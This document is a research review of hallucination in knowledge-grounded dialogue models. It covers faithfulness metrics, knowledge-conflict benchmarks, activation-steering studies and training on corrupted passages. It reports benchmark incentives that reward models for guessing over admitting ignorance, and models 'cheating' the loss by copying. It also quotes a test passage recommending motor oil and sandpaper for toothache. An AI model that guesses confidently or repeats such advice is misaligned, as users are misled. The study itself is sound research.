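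*Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (2023) uses the log ratio for an individual reply as a faithfulness score. A high score means that the document made the reply more probable, but a document can do this without implying the reply. For example, a passage about Nintendo makes "I love Nintendo" more probable. Conversely, a faithful reply that is already probable given the dialogue history gets a score near zero.

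Training a model on examples it can predict without the context may weaken its use of context. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on general instructions and tested them during training with passages that contained made-up answers. On one test, Llama2-7B's rate of answering from the passage rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training and then declined, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The decline persisted when the researchers kept only training examples that came with a context. It nearly disappeared when they removed the 25% of examples whose answers the model predicted best without the context.

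Goyal and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. Early in training, examples that require the context have the highest losses and dominate the updates, so the model learns to use the context. As those losses shrink, the remaining gains come increasingly from examples that the model can also answer from memory, and the updates shift it back towards memory. They proved this for a one-layer network under simplifying assumptions. For large models, the filtering experiment is better evidence because it tested the effect of changing the training data.

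A context can also become redundant partway through an answer. In training, the model predicts each word from the preceding words of the human-written answer, which is called teacher forcing. If the task is to list the top scorers of a given country, the first name identifies the country, and the model can predict the other names without using the context.

Whether an example needs its context therefore depends on the model as well as the text. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) identify the context-dependent examples for each model and mark them with an extra indicator in the prompt. Another approach is to make the rest of the input less informative. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021) found that translation models made limited use of the surrounding sentences, and that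 randomly deleting words from the source sentence during training made the models use them more. The equivalent in dialogue would be to delete parts of H.

### When every passage is relevant

Suppose one model uses a passage only if it bears on the question, while another uses any passage it receives. If every passage in training is gold, both can have the same loss. They differ only when a passage is irrelevant, such as when a search program returns the Sega sentence for the question about Nintendo. Fine-tuning on gold knowledge alone therefore doesn't favor the model that uses only relevant passages.

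People ignored the passage entirely in about a fifth of the audited Wizard of Wikipedia replies, but those passages were also labelled gold. A model trained on these replies can learn how often to ignore a passage, but not to ignore it because it is irrelevant. It may have learned something about relevance in earlier training, but apparently not enough. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study in which the mere presence of a context, relevant or not, led six language models to disregard the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases.

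### Why models might exceed the rate in their data

If L were the whole explanation, GPT-2 would have strayed in about 62% of its replies on Wizard of Wikipedia, but it strayed in 81.2%. Putting q = 0.812 into the formula above gives a loss of 0.76, worse than the 0.66 at q = 0.62. The extra hallucination must therefore come from an imperfect fit or from the way the program samples replies from the model's probabilities.

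Dziri and colleagues proposed several causes but left all of them for future work. Their audit compared GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL, which differ in several respects. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of errors in reasoning models, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that comparing complete systems reveals only the combined effect of their differences. Isolating a cause requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed.

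One possible explanation is that errors build on earlier errors. Under teacher forcing, a model is trained to continue only human-written text, but in use it has to continue its own. Once GPT-2 has written "I have been", a claim about personal experience is the natural continuation. This explanation is plausible, but two errors in a row don't show that the first led to the second. Yu and colleagues also distinguish repeating an error from depending on it. A direct test would be to correct the opening words and check whether the rest of the reply becomes more faithful.

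The effect of sampling is easier to test. The audit used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6, which means that at each step the program keeps the most probable words until their probabilities add up to at least 0.6, and draws only from those. Dziri and colleagues conjecture that the correct reply often has the highest probability and that sampling causes the model to miss it. But if unsupported replies are the more probable ones, the cut-off makes them more frequent. Suppose a reply begins with "I" with probability 0.62 and with "Nintendo" with probability 0.38, and only the replies that begin with "I" are unsupported. "I" alone passes the threshold, so all replies are unsupported, rather than 62% of them. Varying the threshold on the same trained model would show which effect is larger, but the audit used only one setting.

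A third possibility is habits from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of general text. GPT-2 learned from web pages, where people often write about themselves. The filtering experiment by Goyal and colleagues is related evidence because it shows that overlap with a model's memory weakens its use of context. But that experiment concerns remembered facts, so it does little to explain the personal remarks that made up much of GPT-2's hallucination.

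Dziri and colleagues also suspect that the loss itself is fragile when the data are noisy. A reply that the model gives a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, so the model has to give some probability to every odd reply in the data. The FaithDial experiment showed that noisy replies matter, but it did not show that they make a model worse than its data.

In *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that a model can "cheat" the objective by copying the passage. About half the words in human replies also occur in the gold sentence, so predicting the sentence's next word is often an easy way to lower the loss. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 73% of replies from T5-base and 46% from GPT-2 large shared a run of 16 tokens with the gold sentence, compared with 7% of human replies. They added one penalty on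 the most probable word from the passage whenever it was not the right next word, and another on whole replies that copied heavily. Automatic and human evaluations improved, which supports their diagnosis.

Copying explains replies that recite the passage without fitting the conversation. It can't explain GPT-2's unsupported replies, because a copied gold sentence is faithful. Copying produces false replies when the passage is corrupted and irrelevant ones when the passage is a distractor.

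### Gold knowledge or none

In *Towards Fewer Hallucinations in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation via Augmentative and Contrastive Knowledge-Dialogue*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute hallucination to the narrow range of situations in the training data. Dialogue datasets contain turns with gold knowledge and turns with none, but few contain knowledge that is partly wrong. They call the resulting objective "polarized" and argue that a model trained this way tends to use whatever knowledge it receives as if it were correct. They propose adding knowledge with several levels of error to the training data.

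The loss supports part of this argument. It constrains p(u | H, K) only for the kinds of K that occur in training, so it doesn't determine how a model responds to a corrupted passage. A corrupted passage usually looks much like a gold one, so a model will probably treat the two alike. But the argument draws too sharp a contrast. Wizards nearly always chose a sentence, and most of their replies then went beyond it, so a model trained on these conversations learns to use the passage and add to it rather than simply to believe it.

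Sun and colleagues compared a model trained on the original data with one trained on the original data plus all their new examples. The second model saw both more examples and new kinds of reply, so a better result would show that the new examples helped, but not that polarization caused the fault.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, make a different argument about incentives. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Their argument has two parts, one about pretraining and one about how developers score finished models.

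The pretraining part compares writing a valid response with the seemingly easier task of recognizing one. Leaving out two terms that are often small, their bound is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate,

where the misclassification rate measures how often the model's probabilities fail to separate valid responses from random errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't recognize the right one unless it has seen it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all the data are true.

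This bound is of little use for supplied knowledge. The proof allows any set of responses to count as errors, including those unsupported by K, but it assumes that the training data contain no errors, and most Wizard of Wikipedia replies are unsupported by K. Even with cleaner data, the bound could be too weak to matter. When K states a birthday, for example, the input contains the information needed to recognize a supported reply, so a good model could have a misclassification rate near zero, and the bound would then permit an error rate near zero. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), extends the bound to statements "not grounded in the training data (or prompt)". Its justification is that a false statement cannot be grounded in true data, which doesn't cover a true statement that K omits.

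The argument about scoring applies better to dialogue systems given background knowledge. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points more on average than admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had a higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini (20.6% against 16.0%), even though it gave wrong answers far more often (76.8% against 20.8%). If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded 50%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating such penalties in the question.

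The 2025 version notes that accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer. In dialogue, this happens when K doesn't contain what the user asked for. Knowledge F1 also rewards guessing, because a reply with the wrong date can still share words with the gold sentence, while "I don't know" shares none. When K contains a false answer, accuracy scoring rewards giving the true answer from memory, which is unfaithful to K by definition. Changing accuracy scoring so that it doesn't reward guessing would therefore encourage models to admit when knowledge is missing, but not necessarily to be faithful to K.

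### Four ways to train with negative knowledge

Training on negative knowledge makes the objective cover cases that gold knowledge leaves out. The effect of negative knowledge depends on the reply paired with it and on whether training raises or lowers that reply's probability. The table shows the four main designs, using the question of how old Nintendo is as an example.

| Design | Supplied knowledge | Reply | Its probability |
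|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Nintendo sentence and Sega sentence | "Nintendo goes back to 1889." | raised |
| Ignoring the source | Sega sentence, or Nintendo sentence with the year 1989 | "Nintendo goes back to 1889." | raised |
| Doubt | Sega sentence, or Nintendo sentence with the year 1989 | "I'm not sure about that." | raised |
| Contrast | Sega sentence, or Nintendo sentence with the year 1989 | "Nintendo goes back to 1889." | lowered |

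In selection, the model can lower its loss by finding the gold sentence and using it. The strength of this incentive again depends on the mutual information. If the history already predicts the reply, the model doesn't need to find the gold sentence. The model can also take shortcuts, for example if the gold sentence always comes first or the distractor is always about an obviously different subject. Because the gold sentence is always present, selection doesn't train the model to recognize when no passage is suitable.

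Training a model to ignore the source teaches it to give replies that the passage doesn't support. If the model has memorized that Nintendo was founded in 1889, it learns to rely on that fact over a bad passage, which may be what a user wants. If it hasn't, it can lower the loss only by assigning some probability to plausible dates, so it learns to make unsupported statements. Light corruption is less risky. In one of their datasets, Sun and colleagues replaced 10% to 20% of the words in the gold sentence with synonyms and kept the original reply. Where the altered sentence still implies the reply, the model learns to tolerate odd wording rather than to ignore the source.

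Another method keeps the false passage and changes the reply to match it, so that the model learns to say 1989. This reply is faithful to the passage, and training on it counteracts reliance on memory. Goyal and colleagues found that the method helped mainly on tests resembling the added examples. In one experiment, it also lowered accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test with true passages, from 76% to 62%.

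Doubt replaces the original reply with a hedged one. Sun and colleagues made false passages by swapping in antonyms, such as "abolish" for "founded", and paired each with one of nineteen stock evasions chosen at random. For passages with 30% to 50% of the words replaced by synonyms, they placed the original reply between expressions of uncertainty. Stock evasions are very easy to learn. Choosing among nineteen at random gives a loss of log 19, or 2.9, for the whole reply, which is less than the 3.1 per word of an ordinary reply. The model learns when to use them from the way the passages were corrupted. "Nintendo was abolish on 23 September 1889" is ungrammatical, so a model can learn to detect garbled text without learning to detect falsehood.

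A fluent false date is much harder to detect, so training also reduces the model's reliance on genuine passages. Suppose that 20% of the training passages contain a wrong date that the model can't distinguish from a correct one. Under the doubt design, the model minimizes its loss by hedging 20% of the time on every passage that gives a date, including the correct ones. If the model instead learns to ignore the source, it assigns a probability of about 80% to the date in the passage and spreads the rest over other dates. Either way, it becomes less faithful to good knowledge or less likely to use it.

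Contrast compares the same reply under good and bad knowledge. With K⁺ for the gold knowledge and K⁻ for the negative knowledge, one possible loss is

−log [ p(u | H, K⁺) / ( p(u | H, K⁺) + p(u | H, K⁻) ) ].

If the good reply has probability 0.1 under both the correct knowledge and K⁻, the contrastive loss is 0.69. Lowering the probability under K⁻ to 0.01 reduces the loss to 0.10. This makes the reply depend on the knowledge, which the ordinary loss rewards only weakly. But the contrastive loss can fall without the good reply becoming more probable, so training still needs the ordinary loss. The contrastive loss also doesn't specify what the model should say when it has only K⁻, and it is poorly suited to replies such as "Sounds good", which fit almost any passage.

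The FaithDial objective is a variant that keeps the genuine knowledge and compares a good reply with bad ones. Yang and colleagues' penalty is narrower still, since it acts partly on single words. In the form shown in the table, contrast lowers the probability of the same example that the ignoring design raises. The choice between contrast and ignoring depends on whether a true answer from memory is acceptable when the supplied knowledge doesn't support it.

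## Tests in which the supplied knowledge conflicts with what the model remembers

Knowledge-conflict tests show whether a model's reply comes from the supplied knowledge or from its memory. Researchers take questions that the model can answer from memory, supply passages that give different answers, and count how often the replies match the passage, the memory or neither. The passages are nearly always false, so a reply that is faithful to the passage is usually false too.

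### One question under different conditions

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* includes a question about who directed the film *Supercock*. A model that has memorized the correct answer, Gus Trikonis, can give it without a passage. The test then puts the false sentence "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" before the question. Naming Nutter counts as following the passage, naming Trikonis counts as following memory, and refusing or giving a third name counts as neither.

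The study tested five models on 450 such questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. In one condition, the model saw only the false sentence and the question. In another, the model had already given its own answer in the conversation when the user presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a further test on 100 questions, one prompt told the model to use only the document, and the other told it to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often the replies followed the false sentence.

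| Model | Correct without a passage (%) | Followed: passage alone (%) | Followed: after its own answer (%) | Followed: told to use only the document (%) | Followed: told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
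| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The instruction made more difference than anything else in the study. However, the last two columns leave out replies that gave neither answer, which excludes about half of Gemini's replies from the last column.

The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a passage, so they often had no correct memory for the false sentence to contradict. That doesn't fully explain the result, because on the third of the questions with the most popular subjects, four of the models followed the lone false sentence at least 94% of the time, and Llama did so 72% of the time.

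A subject's popularity mattered more after a model had given its own answer. In that case, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 94.6% of the least popular subjects and 71.0% of the most popular. When the prompt only stated GPT-5.5's earlier answer, the model followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time overall. The paper attributes this difference to the structure of the conversation, but the longer conversation also contained the words "New source disagrees", which may have made the model less likely to accept the false sentence.

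### Longer passages and better-known facts

An earlier benchmark, *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024), found that models follow a text less reliably. Its counterfactual part has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from school science. For each question, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, for example that wood is magnetic. The prompt told the 18 models in the study to use only the information in the passage. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but with one it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. The passages were clear enough for people to score 95% on a sample.

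FaithEval counts a reply as right if it mentions the passage's answer, so the score doesn't show how many of the replies it counts as wrong came from memory. Bang and colleagues do say that the models often reverted to common-sense knowledge when they failed. Another part of the benchmark uses passages that lack the answer, and the right response is "unknown". Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, scored 75.8% on the original passages and 7.4% on these. A third part uses two documents that disagree, and the right response is "conflict". The GPT-4 models recognized these conflicts about 89% of the time.

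Newer models have the same difficulty. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 791 questions, each with a true passage and an altered one. The prompt told the models to answer only from the passage and to say "I don't know" if it was insufficient. Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning mode on, did best on the altered passages. It gave the passage's answer 89.6% of the time when the passage was true and 54.2% when it was altered. Gemma-4-31B's rate fell from 85.5% to 42.1%, and Phi-4's from 83.2% to 27.3%.

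Models with poor scores failed in different ways. Qwen3.6-27B declined to answer only 4% of the questions with altered passages and gave some other answer to about 42%. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, followed the altered passage on 39% of questions, declined to answer 46%, and gave some other answer to about 15%. Users would probably prefer that a failing model decline, because declining makes no false claim about what the passage contains.

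Zhang and colleagues also removed the key information from each passage, so that the faithful reply was "I don't know". Qwen3.6-27B still answered 45% of these questions when the passage was otherwise true. Across all their tests, 35 of the 39 models were more likely to answer when the key information was missing than to decline when it was present. Some of the unsupported answers were correct, so they probably came from memory. Such replies are closer to the usual fault in dialogue, where models add to the supplied knowledge more often than they contradict it.

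### What makes a model follow the text

Models almost always followed the passage on film questions, but less consistently on school science questions. This may be because it is plausible that David Nutter directed a film but absurd that wood is magnetic. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied plausibility directly. They first asked six models the same questions in several wordings to find the answers each model gave consistently. They then supplied a passage that agreed with the model's answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible passage that contradicted it. If a model consistently answered that a boulder had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

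The effect of a conflicting passage depended on the task. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with what it remembered, 33.7% with a plausible contradictory passage and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed. Conflict hardly affected copying a sentence from the passage. Plausibility can't fully explain the effect, because models that had to rely on the passage showed no strong preference for the plausible versions.

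GPT-5.2's fall to 33.7% seems to conflict with GPT-5.5's success in using its own knowledge on the film questions, but the tests differed in more than the model. The film prompt supplied a one-sentence document and warned that it might contain errors. Sun and colleagues used full passages. Their plausible contrary answers came from real sources that disagree, so GPT-5.2's answers were not necessarily false, even though it disobeyed its instructions.

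Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 openly available models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Rephrasing the question could change how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points (the abstract gives 80). A fluent passage elaborating the false claim made every model more likely to follow the claim. A paragraph about plant cells, placed between the claim and the question, had no consistent effect. It raised the rate of following the claim from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but lowered it by up to 39 points in the Ministral-3 models. In a conversation, other utterances often separate a fact from the question it answers, so tests that use a single prompt format may mislead.

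In the same study, larger models gave the remembered answer more often, partly because they remember more. The smaller models could not say who wrote the books in the test even without a contrary passage, so they had no remembered answer to give when there was one. Model size still had an effect, though a weaker one, on questions about capitals and official languages, which most of the models could answer from memory.

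Researchers also disagree about which remembered facts models keep when a passage contradicts them. *Three Regimes* found that popularity predicted resistance to a passage, and that the number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, did not improve the prediction. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the best predictor was whether a fact is changeable or disputed, and that models were harder to persuade about such facts. Both results may be right, since the film questions concern facts that hardly ever change. If the second result holds widely, it is a problem for systems that retrieve documents, because models most need up-to-date text for changeable facts.

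### Ignoring good knowledge and repeating bad knowledge

Fouilhé and colleagues give an example of outdated memory. Argentina were football's world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match should follow a passage reporting Spain's win rather than its memory. But if a passage falsely names Brazil as the winner, a model that follows it will repeat the error.

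A model that always follows the supplied passage repeats any errors in it, while one that always relies on its memory ignores even correct passages. Tests that use only false passages can't distinguish a model that judges passages well from one that ignores them all. Scoring also differs between tests, since FaithEval rewards a model for repeating a false passage and studies of misinformation count the same reply as a failure.

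*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that models ignore good information. Its prompts contain no supplied passage, but each states a condition that should decide the answer. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity rules out Einstein and leaves Fermi, but a model may still choose Einstein because the association with him is strong. On 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations. Models made many of these errors despite answering correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

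The paper's theory holds that the association more common in training wins. In general, the odds of one answer against another after reading a text are

odds after reading = odds before reading × how strongly the text favours the answer.

If memory favours Einstein by 99 to 1, the description must favour Fermi by more than 99 to 1 to reverse the choice. The proof assumes that the prompt does not change the relative odds of the two candidates, which sets the last factor to 1. It therefore describes what happens when a model does not use the deciding condition, but it gives no reason to expect that a model would fail to use it after reading a clear passage.

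*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tests whether a model repeats false information from altered passages. The system retrieved three passages for each question and gave them to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Simple rules altered the passages by changing names (for instance, placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid), changing numbers or inserting a negation. The "fooled" rate is the share of previously correct answers that became incorrect.

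| Passages altered | Fooled (%) | Repeated an inserted falsehood (%) | Declined to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 72.0 | 15.2 | 62.9 |

Altered passages often kept the model from answering correctly without making it repeat the falsehood. When all three were altered, it mostly declined to answer. However, 57.6% of the replies that repeated a falsehood also said the information was insufficient, so declining did not always mean that the model had rejected the falsehood. The study used only 37 different questions, and the 72.0% figure has a 95% confidence interval from 51.5% to 92.0%. The rise with the number of altered passages is clear, but the exact rates could differ considerably in another system.

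An ideal model would resist a passage when its memory is right and accept it when its memory is wrong. *Three Regimes* provides a rough check of this with prompts that told the model its earlier answer. Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had first answered wrongly and on 56.6% of those it had answered correctly. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 98.3% and 98.2%, so how often it followed the false sentence did not depend on whether its first answer was right. Because every passage was false, the comparison only suggests that Llama would also have accepted true corrections.

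If training on negative knowledge teaches a model to disregard every passage, the model will repeat fewer falsehoods and do worse on FaithEval, without becoming any better at telling good passages from bad. A fair test would include both true and false passages that contradict the model's memory, and report how often the model follows each kind.

### The competition inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the part of a model that determines whether it answers from the text or from memory. The strongest evidence comes from changing the model's internal state and observing the effect on its answer. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) used pairs of prompts that contained the same false statement and the same question, and differed only in the instruction to use or ignore the statement. The researchers ran these prompts through a version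 of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for the task. They took the output of the attention components, which carry information between words, from one prompt and inserted it into the model's processing of the other. Inserting it in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer.

They then searched for a single direction in the model's internal state that controls the choice. Let h be the state after layer 16, a long list of numbers, and let u be a vector of length 1 that gives the direction. The intervention removes the part of h that lies along u and puts in a chosen amount c:

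h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

If the statement is that London is the capital of France, setting c to 6 steers the model towards "London" and setting it to −6 steers it towards "Paris", with no instruction in the prompt. Minder and colleagues counted a question as a success only if both settings gave the intended answer. The fine-tuned model succeeded on 83% of questions, compared with 95% with written instructions instead. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the ordinary chat version of the model, which had never trained on the task and did much worse with written instructions. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

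These results show that changing one direction can make a model switch between the supplied text and its memory. Control was better when the answer appeared word for word in the statement than when the model had to reason from it, and a good conversational reply rarely copies its source. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), also using interventions, found that the same component can serve both the text and memory, so switching off a supposed memory component is an unreliable remedy. A single controlling direction is still compatible with this finding, because many components with mixed roles may contribute to it.

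Fouilhé and colleagues applied the model's output layer to its intermediate states to see which answer each layer favoured. The two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This correlational evidence shows where the preference becomes readable, but identifying the layers that produce it would require an intervention.

### What to do with a false source

Under the strict standard, a reply must follow the supplied passage even when the passage is false. Ming and colleagues defend this standard for medicine, finance and law, where an answer that doesn't come from the documents can do serious harm. Bang and colleagues note that it conflicts with how developers train models, which prioritises factual accuracy. The argument against the standard is that it leaves a system open to misinformation and to anyone who can tamper with its documents. *Seeing through the Conflict*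 (2026) observes that existing remedies mostly favour either the supplied knowledge or the model's memory and seldom adapt to the situation.

As in the example of the Cape Town Olympics, the right standard depends on what the user wants, which can change within a conversation. Minder and colleagues describe someone who shares an opinion article and asks for its main argument, then for criticisms of it. The first answer should come from the article, while the second needs outside knowledge. When the user's purpose is unclear, the model can attribute the claim, for instance by saying that the document names David Nutter but other sources name Gus Trikonis. This is probably the most useful reply, but it fails under the strict definition because the supplied knowledge doesn't support the second half.

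Models do not yet report disagreements reliably. Sun and colleagues gave the model two conflicting passages and expected it to present both answers. GPT-5.2's F1 score, which here measures how well its choices matched the acceptable answers, was 59.7 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was not.

An instruction to answer only from the text can resolve such conflicts in advance, but it can also lower accuracy. In Fasolino's system, the model answered 77.6% of questions correctly from unaltered passages under this instruction, and 83.7% when it received no passages and could answer from memory. When the retrieved passages did not say which team Colin Kaepernick had played for, the model replied that it had too little information, although it could have answered from memory. Instructions can also cause errors when the text is sound. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look out for conflicting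 answers lowered its accuracy on FaithEval's ordinary passages from 90% to 85%.

The choice of standard also affects the scoring. In the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o judged the answers and sometimes rejected one that matched the passage because the passage was false. One passage said that toothache can be treated at home and recommended motor oil and sandpaper. The expected answer was "yes", and the model under test gave it along with the dangerous advice. GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect. A human reader might agree with that decision, but it means the score no longer measures only faithfulness to the passage.

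### From single questions to dialogue

Most of these tests consist of one question with one short answer. They measure whether a passage can override a model's memory, which is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful reply. A reply could name the director given in the passage and then add three facts that the passage doesn't contain, and most of the scoring methods would still count it as correct. Opinions and personal remarks, which made up about half of the hallucination in the human conversations, hardly appear in these tests.

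The condition in which a model had already given its own answer most resembles dialogue. DeepSeek followed the false sentence in 96.0% of cases when the sentence appeared alone and in 53.4% when it came after the model's own answer. Real conversations contain many earlier statements by the model, some of them wrong, so single-question tests may overestimate how readily a model will accept a correction. These tests also leave out personas, which may conflict with a chatbot's usual habits rather than with a remembered fact.

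## Training dialogue models on distractor and corrupted knowledge

Fine-tuning a dialogue model only on gold knowledge does not train it to handle irrelevant or corrupted passages. Some researchers have therefore altered or withheld the gold sentence during training, and others have added irrelevant facts to it. Human judges found fewer hallucinations or factual errors with three of these methods (ACK-DEF, GLM-Dialog and MixCL). The evidence for the other methods is word overlap with reference texts or how often the model chose a suitable fact.

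### Withholding or replacing the gold sentence

One system in the Wizard of Wikipedia study used two models, the first to pick a sentence from the retrieved text and the second to write a reply from it. The first model picked the same sentence as the human wizard only about a quarter of the time. Some of its other choices could still have supported a good reply, but a second model trained only on the wizard's choices would be poorly prepared for the bad ones. Dinan and colleagues therefore hid the knowledge from the second model in a fraction of the training examples, a technique they called knowledge dropout.

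The target reply stayed the same when the knowledge was missing, so the model was trained to produce a wizard's facts without a source. When the first model chose the knowledge sentence, this training lowered perplexity on human replies from 54.8 to 46.5 on familiar topics and from 88.5 to 84.8 on unseen ones, though word overlap with the human reply barely changed. With the gold sentence on unseen topics, perplexity rose slightly, from 42.7 to 43.7.

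The study didn't measure whether knowledge dropout reduced hallucination. Perplexity doesn't show this either, because a model can lower it by guessing plausible facts. Dinan and colleagues read a sample of conversations between people and the two-stage system and found its statements generally accurate, with an occasional wrong date, name or word. The system also included irrelevant material in its replies. In a chat about dairy farming, a person said cow milk was their favourite, and the system replied that it loved cow milk "especially since the iphone is used in the iphone". It then mentioned twice that the iPhone came out in 2007.

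*Reason first, then respond* (Adolphs, Shuster et al., 2022) describes K2R (Knowledge to Response), a system of two models. The first searches Wikipedia and writes a knowledge sentence, and the second turns that sentence into a reply. In the standard version, the second model trains only on gold sentences, and it repeats almost anything it receives. When the researchers inserted a made-up sentence about huskies delivering hot drinks for companies like Starbucks, the model told the user that huskies work as delivery dogs for such companies.

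Human experts judged 100 replies on unseen topics and found hallucinations in 7% of K2R's replies, compared with 16% for a single model that searched Wikipedia and replied in one step. K2R was also less engaging (53% against 66%). The ratings are for the standard version of K2R, which wasn't trained on wrong knowledge, so such training can't explain the lower hallucination rate. The more likely cause is that K2R splits the task between two models. The second model works from one sentence, so it can't merge facts from several documents into a false statement.

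The researchers also trained a version of K2R on a mix of gold and wrong knowledge. For each example, they drew a number p between 0 and 1 and, with probability 1 − p, replaced the gold sentence with a randomly chosen one. They also gave the model a confidence score of 10 × p, rounded to a whole number, so 10 meant that the sentence was almost certainly gold and 0 that it was almost certainly wrong. The target reply stayed the same even when the sentence was replaced. The table shows the results when the researchers then supplied the gold sentence with different scores. Its shares of wrong sentences are calculated from the sampling rule.

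| Confidence score | Wrong sentences at this score in training | Knowledge F1 | Word overlap with the human reply (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score (standard version) | none | 0.686 | 0.374 |
| 10 | about 2.5% | 0.606 | 0.377 |
| 6 | about 40% | 0.568 | 0.368 |
| 2 | about 80% | 0.478 | 0.336 |
| 0 | about 97.5% | 0.303 | 0.265 |

Even at the highest confidence, training on wrong knowledge lowered the overlap between the model's reply and a correct knowledge sentence by 0.08. The model may only have copied less, since its overlap with the human reply did not fall. At low confidence both scores fell, so the model used less of the knowledge it needed.

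Every row of the table uses the same gold sentences, so a model that assessed relevance independently of the confidence score would have performed about the same at every confidence level. If the wrong sentences were drawn evenly from the 1,247 training topics, one in 1,247 would be on the right topic. The odds that a sentence on the right topic was gold would then be (2.5 / 97.5) × 1,247, or about 32 to 1, even at a score of 0. Yet the model largely followed the score, because only about one training example in 800 combined a score of 0 with a gold sentence, which gave it little opportunity to learn otherwise.

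The score is useful if something else in the system can estimate how reliable a passage is. With sentences from K2R's own first model, raising the score from 0 to 10 increased knowledge F1 from 0.224 to 0.272. The standard version reached 0.292, but its perplexity was higher (17.9 against 14.3) because it gave very low probabilities to human replies whenever the first model's sentence was wrong. Adolphs and colleagues report no human ratings of hallucination for the version with confidence scores.

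### ACK-DEF: garbled knowledge and hedged replies

Sun and colleagues developed ACK-DEF to test their argument that training data are "polarized" between gold knowledge and none. They first split the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations into single exchanges, each with a user's utterance, a gold sentence and the wizard's reply. From these they made their three kinds of new example. For the first, they replaced a few words in the gold sentence with synonyms and kept the wizard's reply. For the second, they replaced more words with synonyms and hedged the reply, combining one of five openings, such as "I am not sure, maybe that", with one of four endings, such as "If I am wrong, please correct me." For the third, they replaced words with antonyms and used one of the nineteen stock evasions as the reply, such as "Oh, I had not heard."

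They then fine-tuned two copies of PLATO, a model already trained on general conversations, one on only the original examples and the other on both the original and the new ones. They also altered the test conversations in the same three ways, which gave four test sets including the unaltered one. Three annotators judged whether the replies in 400 samples from the four sets contained hallucinations. The table also gives knowledge F1 on unseen topics, which compares the reply with the original gold sentence even when the model was given an altered one.

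| Test passages | Hallucinated, original training (%) | Hallucinated, ACK-DEF (%) | Knowledge F1, original training | Knowledge F1, ACK-DEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 13.00 | 14.00 | 0.4736 | 0.4535 |
| 10–20% synonyms | 23.67 | 17.33 | 0.3452 | 0.3579 |
| 30–50% synonyms | 33.67 | 24.33 | 0.2152 | 0.2481 |
| Antonyms | 21.67 | 5.67 | 0.3830 | 0.1116 |
| All four | 23.00 | 15.33 | – | – |

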